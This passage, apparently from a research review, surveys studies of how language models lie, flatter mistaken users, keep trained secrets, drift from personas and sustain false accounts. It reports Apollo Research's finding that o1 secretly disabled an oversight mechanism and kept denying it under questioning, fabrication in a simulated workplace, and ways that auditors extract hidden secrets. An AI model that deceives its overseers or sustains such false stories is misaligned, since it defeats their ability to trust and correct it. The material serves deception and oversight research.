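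A third possibility is that some of the twelve heads carry the instruction to lie. If the model no longer processes the word "lie", it will answer the question as usual, but this wouldn't be a failure of inhibition. The search would pick out these heads as readily as any others, because it selected heads only for their effect on lying.

The return of the truth also doesn't show that it was there all along, because a later layer could look up the capital afresh once the lie was removed. Another of Huan and colleagues' experiments has the same ambiguity. They pushed the middle layers' activations towards honesty while the model was told to lie, and honest answers rose from 20% to 60%. The later layers, which they had left alone, then moved the activations still closer to those of truthful answers. This shows that the late layers can still produce the truth after a lie has started to form, but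 it doesn't show where they get it.

A more direct test would compare a model that knows the truth and lies with a model that has learned only the falsehood. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, tried this with GPT-2, a very small model from 2019. One copy learned to answer correctly unless the prompt contained a trigger word, in which case it gave a wrong answer. A second copy learned only the wrong answers. Nyoma arranged the hidden states for each prompt in a table *H*, with one row per token, and measured how much of it lay outside its eight main directions:

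RR(*H*) = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

The σ values are the table's singular values, which measure how much of it falls along each direction, from largest to smallest. The result was .165 when the model that knew the truth lied and .077 when the other copy gave the same wrong answers. Nyoma takes the difference as a sign of conflict between the lie and the known truth.

Prompt length could explain most of the lying condition's higher score. A table with eight rows or fewer always scores zero, so for short questions a few extra tokens can raise the score considerably, and only the lying condition had the trigger word. Without the trigger, the model that knew the truth scored .076, almost the same as the copy that had learned only falsehoods. In a separate test on a Qwen model, Nyoma lengthened the honest prompts with filler to match the lying ones. All 20 lies still scored higher, but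 by a factor of 1.33 instead of 1.49. Repeated filler may also add less variety than ordinary text. The design suits the question well, but it needs larger models and prompts that match in length without filler.

### Agreeing with a user's mistake

Sycophancy, in language models, means agreeing with a user who is wrong. It resembles lying if the model can tell that the user is wrong, and Pandey's study asks whether it can. In the sycophancy prompts, a user names an answer to a trivia question and asks whether it is correct. In the instructed-lying prompts, the model is either a dishonest assistant with orders to assert a wrong answer or an honest one. For each task, Pandey ranked every attention head by how much its output changed between the two kinds of prompt:

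importance = | *W* · (*v*₁ − *v*₂) |

where *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the head's average values under the two conditions, and *W* converts them into what the head adds to the hidden state. Rank correlations between the two tasks ranged from .73 to .93 in seven models. A correlation of 1 would mean that both tasks put the heads in exactly the same order.

| Model | Rank correlation, all heads | Top heads in common | Overlap compared with chance |
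|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | .74 | 6 of 15 | 5.5 times |
| Gemma-2-9B | .73 | 7 of 26 | 7.0 times |
| Qwen3-8B | .91 | 25 of 34 | 24.9 times |
| Mistral-7B | .85 | 11 of 32 | 11.0 times |
| Mixtral-8x7B | .93 | 20 of 32 | 20.0 times |
| Phi-4 | .89 | 10 of 40 | 10.0 times |
| Llama-3.3-70B | .87 | 26 of 72 | 25.7 times |

The correlations look more uniform than the overlap among the most important heads, which ranges from a quarter to three quarters. Some overlap is normal between any two tasks, because certain heads are active in nearly every task. Pandey found that the overlap for unrelated tasks, such as judging sentiment, was four to seven times the chance level, and the two Gemma figures are no higher. For the smaller Gemma model, more detailed evidence makes up for this. When Pandey copied activations along individual connections between heads, the effects correlated at .97 or more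 across sycophancy, instructed lying and plain true-or-false judgements. Results for Phi-4 were similar.

Pandey then silenced the heads involved in both sycophancy and true-or-false judgements. In Gemma-2-2B, agreement with mistaken users rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on the true-or-false statements hardly changed, from 69% to 70%. Silencing these heads made the model less honest, whereas silencing heads in Huan and colleagues' experiment made a model more honest. The heads seem to signal that a claim is wrong, and Gemma uses this signal to contradict the user. If anything here counts as inhibition, it is the suppression of agreement, which became much more common without the heads.

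That interpretation does not hold for every model. Qwen3-8B agreed with the mistaken user on every test question, and silencing its shared heads reduced agreement by 61 percentage points. In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the heads' outputs with their averages had no clear effect (+3.5 points, interval −10 to 17), perhaps because other heads can perform the same function in a model of that size. However, removing a whole direction from the activations in the same model raised agreement by 10.5 points.

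Pandey concludes that the models register the error and agree anyway. Qwen3-8B is a good test of this because it always agreed, so the signal in its activations can't come from cases where it disagreed. A probe trained on its activations during the sycophancy task still separated true from false statements in the other task. Given one true and one false statement, the probe would rank them correctly about 85% of the time, but the model's own true-or-false answers were right only 50% of the time. In this case, information about the truth was present in the activations but had little effect on what the model said.

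A model can have the information without computing the right answer and then overriding it. Pandey looked for an override by using the logit lens to compare trials in which the model gave in with trials in which it resisted. In Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, the difference between the two groups peaked in the later layers, before the top one, and then shrank. Pandey interprets this as the last layers overriding a correct answer. But if the model had first worked out the correct answer in both groups, the groups should look alike until the override and differ only afterwards. In Llama-3.1-70B, the difference was largest at the top layer, which fits a late override better, but the curve would look the same if the lens picked up nothing useful in the middle layers.

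Training against sycophancy seems to change how models use the signal more than the signal itself. Meta built Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B on the same base model. Llama-3.1 agreed with mistaken users 39% of the time and Llama-3.3 did so 3.5% of the time, but the number of top heads that sycophancy shared with true-or-false judgements fell only from 57 to 51 out of 72.

### A truth that the model turns around

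When asked to lie about whether a statement is true, a model could also work out the correct answer and reverse it, rather than suppress or ignore it. *Representations in Motion* (Yang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of this in small Llama, OLMo and Qwen models.

They showed a model true and false statements, such as the false one that Beijing is a city in Serbia, and told it to judge them honestly or to lie. At each layer they subtracted the average hidden state for false statements from the average for true ones. This gave one direction for the honest condition, *d*(honest), and another for the lying condition, *d*(lying). They then measured the angle between the two:

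*c*(*l*) = cos(*d*(honest, *l*), *d*(lying, *l*))

A *c* of 1 means that the model separates true from false in the same way under both instructions, and −1 means that it does so in opposite ways. The largest drop in *c* from any layer in the first half of the model to any layer in the second half summarizes the change as one number between 0 and 2.

Once true and false statements had separated, the two directions were roughly parallel. They diverged to right angles in the middle layers and were nearly opposite by the later layers. Yang and colleagues infer that the model first retrieves the fact in the same way whatever its instructions, then transforms it to fit them. The pattern appeared with many of the 156 wordings they tried for the instruction to lie.

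In its early layers, the model separated true from false statements in the same way under both instructions. The replies do not explain this, so it counts against pure construction, at least for questions of this kind. Opposite directions near the top of the model would follow from the replies alone, because the hidden state there has to reflect the next word, and a lying model says "false" where an honest one says "true".

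Two-answer questions cause a similar problem for an earlier study. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) reports that probes on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B could predict the model's answer, "True" or "False", by the middle layers, even when the model was instructed to deceive. It suggests that the model keeps the facts and changes only its choice of word, at a late stage, but says that probes can't prove this. When a model lies reliably on such questions, its answer is always the opposite of the truth, so reversing a probe's prediction of the lie gives the truth. The probe's success therefore doesn't show whether the middle layers hold the truth or the lie.

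To see what the turning depends on, Yang and colleagues inserted the average activations of attention heads from lying runs into honest ones. Doing this for a handful of heads in the middle layers shifted most of the model's answers towards lies and also made the directions turn. Doing it for the same number of randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. The researchers claim only that the lie and the turning have a common cause, because the experiment doesn't show that one produces the other.

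A similar turning occurred in a task that involved no lying. When the model had to report whether an object was to the left or right from another person's position, the direction that separated left from right also turned. When the model did not know an answer, true and false statements were less clearly separated and there was no single direction to follow. The turning may therefore distinguish a lie from an error, but not from an honest answer that requires a change of viewpoint.

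Inhibition is therefore a doubtful name for what happens in a true-or-false lie. The model seems to use the truth to produce the falsehood, and nothing in the results requires a separate process that blocks a competing answer. Someone who has to give the opposite of every answer in a parlour game may do something similar after enough practice. But the experiments do not rule out suppression, because the heads that turn the direction might do so by weakening the true answer while strengthening the false one.

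Reversing the true answer is enough for the car seller's first denial, because "yes" has one obvious opposite. A lie about the capital of Australia takes more than reversal, because "not Canberra" leaves many cities to choose from, and the story about the scratch in the car park takes more still. The model has to make up part of those lies even if the truth is available.

### Lies without an instruction to lie

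In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers told the model to lie. A dealer might instead tell the car seller only to get full price, leaving it to decide what to say about the accident. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the two situations in Llama-3.1-70B. Each prompt stated a fact and a scenario, and either told the model to deceive or only gave it a reason to. A judge model classified the uninstructed replies as honest, made up, or missing something important.

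For both instructed and uninstructed deception, Luikham computed the direction in the activations that separates deceptive from honest cases. The two directions, measured while the model wrote its reply, had a cosine of .52 for made-up claims and .44 for omissions, compared with about .01 for random directions. So the two kinds of deception partly overlap. Subtracting the instructed direction from the activations also made the model more honest when nobody had told it to lie. Its average score for omission fell from 49.7 to 17.4 on a scale from 0 to 100.

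At the last token of the prompt, just before the reply, the two directions had almost nothing in common (cosines of .05 and .01). A probe at that position predicted whether an uninstructed reply would be deceptive with only 53% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. This is roughly where Huan and colleagues found their scratchpad. If the result applies to other models, an uninstructed lie may not form at that position at all. The model might still be undecided, and the first words sampled could determine whether it lies. But a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form, and Luikham found that directions taken from this position worked best for changing the model's behaviour.

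Small groups of heads also matter when nobody asks for a lie. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, studied four open models that reason in writing, in five settings that reward deception. In one, the model sells a used car and has a private list of its defects. The researchers cut off the reasoning after a given sentence *k*, generated 50 continuations, and counted how many ended in deception. A jump of more than 30 percentage points from one sentence to the next marked a commitment to deceive:

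Δ(*k*) = *p*(deceptive after sentence *k*) − *p*(deceptive after sentence *k* − 1) > 0.3

They made such commitments less likely by altering the activations of fewer than 10% of the attention heads at individual sentences. The heads they chose in one setting also worked in others, so these heads can't merely have been responding to an order to lie, as some of Huan and colleagues' twelve might have been. They may have altered many more than twelve heads, since 10% of the heads in a model like Llama-3.1-8B is about a hundred. Here, too, a model that becomes more honest after an intervention may have lost either its reason to deceive or its ability to.

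Directions have also been studied in models that sell without being told to lie. Yang and colleagues report that when a model played a salesman with an incentive to overstate a product's quality, the paths its activations took through the layers also diverged. The car seller may therefore handle its first denial in much the same way whether or not the dealer explicitly tells it to lie. This may not hold for its later answers, because most of these studies examined a single answer, often a single word. The mechanism that turns "yes" into "no" need not be the one that lets the seller name the same car park when asked about the scratch ten questions later.

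## How long models keep secrets and personas in conversation

By the tenth question, the car seller's act could have broken down in several ways. The model might have forgotten its role and started advising the buyer to compare prices at other dealers. It might have leaked the fact it was hiding, for example by suggesting that someone check the hinges of the left front door. Or it might have abandoned the lie and admitted that the car had been in a collision. Each failure can occur without the others. A model may still deny the accident after it stops acting like a salesman, or reveal the repair while playing the role perfectly. Most experiments measure whether models forget a role or leak a fact, and very few measure whether they abandon a lie.

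### Models trained to keep a secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of models, each to use a different piece of secret information while refusing to reveal it.

The secret-word model learned a word such as "gold" from 300 conversations in which an assistant gave hints and a user guessed. The word never appeared, so the model had to infer it from the hints. One hint for "gold" was that its chemical symbol matches Australia's country code. Another 150 examples showed the assistant refusing to name the word.

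The hidden-rule model received an ordinary question together with an instruction in Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits. For example, it might have to explain why people need sleep while obeying an encoded instruction to answer in as few words as possible. It was trained on about 43,000 examples of obeying such instructions and 5,000 of refusing to reveal them.

The gender model had two versions, one that learned its users were women and one that learned they were men. Its 500 examples were questions such as how much iron the user should have each day, which the first version learned to answer with 18 milligrams and the second with 8. Both versions also learned to deny knowing the user's gender.

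The secret-word model kept its secret without lying. It admitted that it had a word, declined to name it, and offered another hint. When a user asked the gender model what their gender was, "just between us", it replied that it had no information about this and could not determine it from the conversation. Yet it did about as well on questions with different right answers for men and women as an ordinary model that had the user's gender in its prompt, so it could use the information it denied having.

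The researchers tested how well the model kept its secrets by having a smaller language model, the auditor, guess them. They told the auditor what kind of secret to look for and showed it one exchange in which someone pressed the first model to reveal the secret. In some trials they also gave the auditor information from the first model's activations or used a trick to make the first model write more. The figures for the word and the gender are percentages of correct guesses. The figures for the hidden rule are average scores for how closely the best of five guesses matched it.

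| What the auditor had | Secret word | Hidden rule | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the reply | 1 | 13 | 50 |
| Words from the logit lens | 4 | 21 | 66 |
| Descriptions from a sparse autoencoder | 1 | 26 | 87 |
| The end of a reply that began "My secret is:" | 4 | 96 | 95 |
| The end of a user's message that began "Yes, it's:" | 7 | 97 | 98 |

A sparse autoencoder splits activations into many features, each with a short description of what tends to trigger it. Its 87% result for gender shows that the information was often active while the model denied having it.

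The tricks in the last two rows need no access to activations. In one, the researchers wrote the first words of the model's reply and let the model finish it. In the other, they had the model continue a message from the user, who was supposedly guessing the secret. With this second trick, the gender model revealed the secret almost every time. Its training had apparently taught it to deny the information when writing as the assistant, and it stopped doing so when it wrote as the user.

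The secret word was much harder to extract. Cywiński and colleagues attribute this to the training, which strongly suppressed that one English word, and they had more success when they also asked for it in another language. The model seems to have learned to withhold a particular response much more than the idea behind it.

Reading the activations also helped little with the secret word. The researchers explain that a model can refuse a direct request without representing the secret, so the activations often contain no trace of it. Keeping a secret differs from lying in this respect. A model can answer any question about a secret with "I can't tell you that", whatever the secret is. If the car seller said that about accidents, the buyer would become suspicious, and to deny the accident convincingly, the seller has to know which details to deny.

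The results do not show how long a model would keep a secret, because each audit covered only one exchange. Cywiński and colleagues accept that a person or a capable model might uncover these secrets just by talking for longer to the one keeping them.

### How a secret shows in other writing

A secret can also affect what a model writes when nobody is asking about it. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave seven models a secret word, told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story about anything. The fifteen secret words included "lighthouse", "patience" and "bracket". None of the stories contained the secret word. But when the word was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. When it was "violin", Claude Sonnet 4.6 described a slender stringed instrument and a bow.

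Holtzman and West measured the leak by giving another copy of the same model two stories written with different secret words and asking which story had been written with a particular word. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. In a harder test, the copy saw one story and had up to twenty attempts to name the secret word. They then repeated the experiment with a stronger instruction to the model writing the stories, telling it to avoid any theme, image or wording connected with the secret.

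| Model | Right story, writer told not to reveal the word (%) | Right story, writer told to avoid its themes (%) | Word named, out of 30 (writer told not to reveal it) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3 | 26.7 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1 | 25.0 | 14 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6 | 47.5 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5 | 26.0 | 8 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9 | 30.3 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6 | 21.0 | 0 |
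| GPT-5.4 | 41.9 | 8.8 | 1 |

The low figures in the middle column come from overcorrection. When told to avoid "patience", Opus 4.6 wrote about a man who smashes plates and drives at over ninety miles an hour. A reader looking for patience will wrongly choose the other story. Of the fifteen stories Sonnet 4.6 wrote while avoiding a secret word, it set ten or eleven in a lighthouse, but not the one whose secret was "lighthouse". Someone who had read several of them could have noticed that this one was different.

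The stronger instruction still made the secret word harder to name. Across all seven models, readers named it in 45 of 210 attempts when the writer had the ordinary instruction, but in only 2 of 210 with the stronger one. To use the avoidance as a clue, a reader has to know that the writer is avoiding something and have a candidate word to test. When Holtzman and West told readers to look for conspicuous gaps, accuracy rose above 50% for Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 but not for the other four models they tried.

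They conclude that all seven models leak. The evidence is good for the five models in which readers usually chose the right story. The researchers retested some of those five with a random list of nouns and found a somewhat weaker effect in each. The evidence is weaker for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the claim depends on readers choosing the wrong story slightly more often than chance. The 420 trials per model are consistent with comparing every pair of fifteen stories four times, so a few odd stories could shift the total. With GPT-5.4, the reader was right every time for "entropy" and never for "bracket". The significance tests treat the 420 trials as independent, which makes small differences from 50% look more certain than they are.

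Being told to keep the secret helped most models. When Holtzman and West gave five models the word without asking for secrecy, readers chose the right story 97% to 100% of the time for four of them. The instruction lowered this rate by 20 to 27 percentage points for three of those four, and by far more for GPT-5.4. For Opus 4.6, the rate was 78% with or without the instruction. The leak therefore seems to happen because having the word in the prompt influences the model's choice of setting or main character, and not because the model is trying to suppress the word, as the white-bear idea would predict.

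Larger models leaked more. In the Llama family, models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no measurable leak, while readers of stories by the 70-billion model were right 84% of the time. Gemma models showed a similar jump between 4 and 12 billion parameters. In the Stroop results, by contrast, larger models were better at holding back a competing word. The two tests may measure different things, since a small model won't leak a secret if its instructions have no effect on the story it writes.

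How much freedom the task gave the models also mattered. Short jokes leaked nothing, because the models told much the same joke every time. Opus 4.6 told one about scientists and atoms for eleven of its fifteen secrets. Only Llama 4 clearly leaked its secrets in five-paragraph essays. The car seller is therefore safest when the buyer asks short factual questions. A request for a friendly description of the car would be riskier, since the seller might talk about the doors enough to raise suspicion.

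The seller's cover story might even help hide the collision. In another version of the experiment, Holtzman and West told the models to think about a different word instead of the secret. With Llama 4, readers' accuracy fell to 51% on the real secret but was 71% on the substitute word. A similar result would suit the seller, because the scratch in the car park would leak instead of the collision. But nobody has tested this with a cover story instead of a single word.

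### Drift from the assistant character

Chat models also have a character to keep up. Developers train them to behave as a helpful assistant, and the people who use them can assign another persona on top. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured how far three open models move from their trained character during a conversation. They recorded activations while each model answered questions as itself and while it played a wide range of characters, from consultants to ghosts. They then subtracted one average from the other:

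*v* = average activations as the assistant − average activations in other roles

The further a reply's activations point along *v*, the more assistant-like the model is at that moment.

A second model then played the user in 100 conversations in each of four areas, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The three models stayed within the range of their usual character when helping with coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. In at least one case, this led Llama 3.3 70B to encourage suicidal thoughts in a distressed simulated user.

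The averages move steadily over the turns, but the length of the conversation may not be the cause. Lu and colleagues found that the content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. This suggests that the model takes up a position that suits the latest message, rather than drifting a little further from its last position each turn, and that therapy and philosophy conversations contain more and more messages that call for an unusual position. If so, the buyer could presumably bring a car seller that had drifted out of its role back to it by asking an ordinary question about the car, such as what its tyre pressures should be.

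The researchers also found a way to hold a model in place. At several layers, they changed the hidden state *h* by the rule

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

where ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ measures how assistant-like the state is and τ is the lowest value they allow. If the value is 2 and the limit is 5, the rule adds 3 units of *v*, and if the value is already above 5, it does nothing. This cut harmful answers to prompts that use a persona to get around safety training by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of ability.

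The coding conversations that showed little change had at most 15 turns. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied much longer ones, using 57 real sessions in which people had worked with AI agents, mostly on software. Some sessions lasted thousands of steps. At chosen points, they copied the session, told the model to set the task aside, asked it a question such as which programming language it liked best, and then discarded the copy. A model fresh from training tends to answer that it has no preferences. After a long session, it might say "Python" and explain why.

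A judge model scored each answer from 0 (out of character) to 3 (fully assistant-like). The researchers compared answers given after the real session with answers given after meaningless filler of the same length:

Δ = average score after filler − average score after the real session

In a test of 23 models on one session of 1,242 user turns, 17 had a gap of at least 0.3 points. The gap varied widely, even between models from the same company. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of 0.83, and Claude Opus 4.1 had almost none. Neither the developer nor the ability to reason in writing predicted which models would change. The gap also varied widely in a later round with models available in September 2026. Claude Opus 5 had the largest gap of all, at 1.20, GPT-6 was close to zero, and Claude Fable 5.1 fell in between.

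Here too, the change did not build up over time. Across the 57 sessions, it was present at the first measurement and then shrank slightly. It persisted when the software replaced the older part of a session with a summary, which happened 169 times.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the judge. Ding and colleagues' main judge gave an average gap of 0.165 over all the sessions, but when they used judges from five model families, some found a gap in the opposite direction. The average of two of those judges was indistinguishable from zero. The judges agreed more on which models changed most. The models scored nearly perfectly on questions about what they are after both the real sessions and the filler, so they had not forgotten that they were AI assistants. They had become freer about tastes and opinions, which is a minor lapse for a deceptive model compared with forgetting what it is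 supposed to hide.

### Why an assigned role might fade

Stronger evidence of gradual fading comes from personas that exist only in a model's instructions. Leins and colleagues had four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Every four turns, judges scored the displayed symptoms from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 at turn 4 to 7.6 at turn 28.

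One proposed cause is attention decay. When a model produces a token, attention divides a fixed total among all the earlier tokens. The share that goes to the instructions is

share = Σ *e*^*s*(*i*) over the instructions / Σ *e*^*s*(*j*) over the whole text

where *s* measures how well an earlier token matches what the model is looking for. If all tokens matched equally well, 500 tokens of instructions would get half of the attention in a text of 1,000 tokens and a twentieth in a text of 10,000. Real tokens do not match equally well, and a model can learn to give its instructions high scores. But unless those scores keep pace with the growing text, the instructions lose influence. Leins and colleagues credit the idea to Li and colleagues, who in 2024 found a marked drift from instructions within eight rounds of conversation.

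Leins and colleagues' data fit this reasonably well. The share falls fastest at the beginning, when each new turn is large relative to the text so far, and roughly 8 of the 20 points disappeared between turns 4 and 8. Repeating the instructions near the end of the text should also help, and it did. Repeating the whole persona slowed the later decline by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder slowed it by 22% to 27%. A note from a second model explaining which symptoms the student had stopped showing worked best, reducing the decline by 87%, but no method stopped it altogether.

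Part of the fall may have a simpler explanation. A student who has already described losing her homework has less reason to bring it up again, and the judges saw only four turns at a time. Without transcripts of real students for comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the fall is a failure to stay in character.

Attention decay can't explain the other results either. Lu and colleagues' models got their character from training, so there were no written instructions for them to stop attending to. In ContextEcho, the filler had the same length and structure as the real session, so length alone can't explain why their results differed. The content of the conversation must have its own effect.

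Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, found such an influence in debates between models. When two copies of a model debated each other for 20 turns, they ended up writing in a style typical of that model, whatever the topic. When two different models debated, each moved towards the other's style, to different degrees. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed little and drew its partners towards its own style, while GPT-4.1 nano adapted easily. These are changes of style, so a car seller that picked up the buyer's way of writing could still deny the accident.

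A model may also keep up a lie for longer than the persona that tells it. Leins and colleagues cite earlier work in which models stayed in character when asked about it directly, even though the character was fading from their ordinary conversation. A direct question may make the model follow the relevant instruction again. If so, the seller might lose its sales patter over a long talk about finance and still answer "no" when the buyer asks about accidents. It would be more likely to reveal the accidents in unprompted remarks between such questions.

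### False accounts over long tasks

None of these experiments followed a false account. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LH-Deception*, came closer with a simulated workplace. One model, the performer, acted as a consultant to a start-up and worked through 14 tasks, each building on the earlier ones, from estimating the market to planning the launch. A second model supervised it, gave feedback, and kept running scores for trust, satisfaction and comfort. The performer had up to three attempts at each task. The software sometimes added a complication, such as lost survey data or investors who threatened to withdraw $500,000. Afterwards, a third model, the auditor, read the full record and marked the replies it judged deceptive.

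Eleven models each played the performer twenty times. The share of replies that the auditor marked as deceptive ranged from 21% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79% for the March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3, with o3 at 41% and GPT-4o at 64%. The models mostly deceived by making things up, and less often by withholding information or being evasive. Xu and colleagues examined GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3.1 more closely and found that both deceived more often as the pressure rose from low to high. At the most extreme pressure, GPT-4o's rate fell, apparently because it responded to the crisis by stressing the need to be honest.

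The researchers describe "chains of deception", in which a performer departs a little from its instructions, is not corrected, and ends up inventing information. In one case, the supervisor repeatedly told Gemini 2.5 Pro how to cite its documents, but it kept citing them wrongly while claiming to have absorbed the requirement. An auditor that read the whole record found 7.1% more deceptive replies than one that saw only the step after each complication.

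It is unclear how many of these replies were lies. The auditor judged only the text, and a model that invents survey results may be trying to please the supervisor or may just be producing something plausible. People checked a sample of the auditor's verdicts, but they too could see only what the models wrote. Gemini's claim about its citations looks more like a lie, since the correct format was in its context, but it may have believed that it was complying. The auditor marked each reply separately, so the rates measure how often the performers misled the supervisor, not how long they kept up any one story.

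The best-known evidence on how long models keep up a deception comes from *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, published in 2024 by Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation. The researchers gave models a goal and put them in situations where deceiving their developers would serve it, for instance by secretly switching off a mechanism meant to oversee them. Some models did so, and the researchers then asked them what had happened. OpenAI's o1, one of the first models to reason at length before answering, kept up its deception in more than 85% of follow-up questions, and often throughout longer interrogations.

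In these interviews, o1 did what the car seller has to do, without being told to lie in its answers. The model is long out of date, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones, but it does show that by the end of 2024 a language model could stand by a false account under questioning. o1 could reason in private before every answer, so it is unclear how much of its persistence depended on that reasoning.

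### When the disguise is the ordinary assistant

Whether a model would give away a deception by failing to stay in character depends on the character, so persona studies alone don't show that models are poor at sustained deception. The student with ADHD is far from how a chat model normally behaves, so the model has to keep pushing against its training, and when the persona fades, the familiar assistant returns. A model that wanted to hide an aim from its developers would most likely pose as that same assistant, so drifting towards its normal manner would improve the disguise.

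The car seller is in much the same position. A polite, well-informed salesman who answers questions about mileage is hardly different from an assistant, so the model has little persona to lose. If conversations about cars are like those about coding, with one practical question after another, Lu and colleagues' results suggest that the model would stay close to its usual character throughout. It might move further from it if the buyer talked about something personal, such as her divorce, than if she kept to questions about the car.

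Developers train an assistant to be honest as well as to have a certain manner, however, and Lu and colleagues found that "transparent" was among the traits closest to the assistant end of their axis. Returning to its usual character could therefore make a model more convincing as a seller but less likely to keep lying. If its instructions had lost their influence, it would still sound friendly and competent, but when the buyer asked about accidents, it might truthfully say that there had been one.

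This need not happen, as Cywiński and colleagues' gender model shows. Training had built the lie into the assistant character itself, so the model kept the secret while it stayed in character and revealed it when it wrote as the user. Whether drift exposes a deception therefore depends on where the deception comes from. A lie that exists only in the dealer's instructions may fade as their influence fades, while a lie trained into the weights would return along with the assistant's usual manner.

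### Whether a lie in the transcript supports itself

The car seller can use its written story about the scratch as notes, but the story may also make further denials more likely, because models tend to continue a text the way it began. Ko and Geiping refer to research on models "being trapped by conversation history", and the chains of deception in LH-Deception would fit the same tendency. If this tendency applies to lies, a denial should become more stable with each repetition, because each one adds another "no" to the conversation that reinforces the "no" in the instructions.

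Apollo's figure of 85% is an average over questions, so it doesn't show whether o1's earlier denials supported its later ones. If o1 had an 85% chance of keeping up the lie at each question, whatever it had answered before, it would get through ten questions in only about one interview in five (0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20). If its earlier denials supported the later ones, the failures would be concentrated in a few interviews where it confessed early and then stayed honest, and it could last for ten questions in most of the others.

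Other results suggest that the transcript has a limited influence on what a model says. Lu and colleagues found that the latest message affected their models more than the models' previous state did, so a pointed question might outweigh a long run of denials. When Lindsey inserted a random word into a model's response, the model usually disowned it, so a model will not always stand by a statement just because it is in the transcript.

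A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give a model the dealer's instructions in two sets of conversations. In one set, they would let it deny the accident. In the other, they would replace the denial with a remark that the seller would have to look at the file. Both sets would continue with the same ten questions. If the model admitted the collision less often after its own denial, the first lie would be making later ones more likely. In half of each set, the researchers could also delete the dealer's instructions after the first answer. A model that still denied the accident would then have nothing left in its text to show that the story was false, so by the definition used for lies and errors, it would no longer be lying.

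## Whether a consistent lie needs written reasoning

If the dealer turned off the car seller's written reasoning, the model would still answer every question, but how consistent its answers were would depend on how much it can work out before writing anything down. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so a long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through written tokens. This serial-depth argument is the main reason to expect that a difficult lie will leave a trace in text.

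### How much fits between two tokens

Layers are hard to use as a unit in this argument because it is unclear what qualifies as one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count elementary operations instead. They treat the model's calculation as a circuit of gates, each of which performs a simple operation, such as addition or multiplication, on one or two numbers. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output.

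Operations that can run in parallel do not add to the depth. Adding up eight numbers takes seven additions but only three rounds, because a circuit can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of results, then the last pair. In general, adding *n* numbers takes log₂ *n* rounds, rounded up.

The depth of a function *f* is then

depth(*f*) = the smallest value, over all circuits that compute *f*, of the longest path in the circuit

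Opaque serial depth is the circuit depth between one point that people can interpret, such as a written token, and the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude impossibly large circuits, since a table listing the right output for every input could replace almost any calculation. Finding the shallowest circuit is impractical, but any circuit that performs the same calculation gives an upper bound. For Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum input length, the bounds range from 4,490 for the smallest model to 11,662 for the largest.

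Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a similar measure with a stricter rule about which tokens count as interpretable. For a standard model they give the approximation

depth ≈ *L* · (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17)

where *L* is the number of layers, *d* is the length of the hidden state, *S* is the number of tokens in the text, and the brackets mean rounding up. A model with 80 layers and hidden states of 8,192 numbers, reading 131,072 tokens, would have a depth of 80 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 6,880. With a text eight times as long, the depth would be 7,120. A growing transcript therefore gives the car seller more to read but hardly any more room for reasoning in sequence.

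These figures are upper limits on the number of elementary operations. A step of ordinary reasoning, such as noticing that two claims conflict, may take many such operations, and neither paper gives a way to convert operations into reasoning steps.

### Counting the steps in a lie

The seller's first denial takes about three dependent steps. The model has to recognise that the buyer is asking about accidents, find the collision and the instruction to hide it, and use both to produce the answer "no".

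The label showing that the left front door is newer than the car is harder to explain away. Suppose that the seller has made five claims by then: the car has never been in an accident, the door had a scratch, the scratch happened in a car park, a previous owner had the door resprayed, and the insurer paid. To add a story about the new door, the model has to:

1. infer from the label that someone replaced the door;
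2. see that a respray does not account for this;
3. think of an explanation;
4. check it against the five claims;
5. combine the results of the checks;
6. begin the reply.

The five checks do not depend on each other, so the model can do them in parallel, and they count as one step. Combining five results takes three rounds of two-input gates, and combining fifty would take only six. The chain gets longer when an idea fails a check. For example, the model might first think of saying that the owner replaced the door because of the scratch. That conflicts with the respray, so the model has to repeat steps 3 to 5 with another idea, perhaps that the lock broke, the owner fitted a new door, and the scratch came later.

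| Explanations rejected first | Dependent steps, claims checked together | Dependent steps, claims checked one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 10 |
| One | 9 | 17 |
| Two | 12 | 24 |

The counts are rough, and a model that compared several explanations at once could avoid some of the repetition. But the counts still show that the number of false starts matters more than the number of earlier claims.

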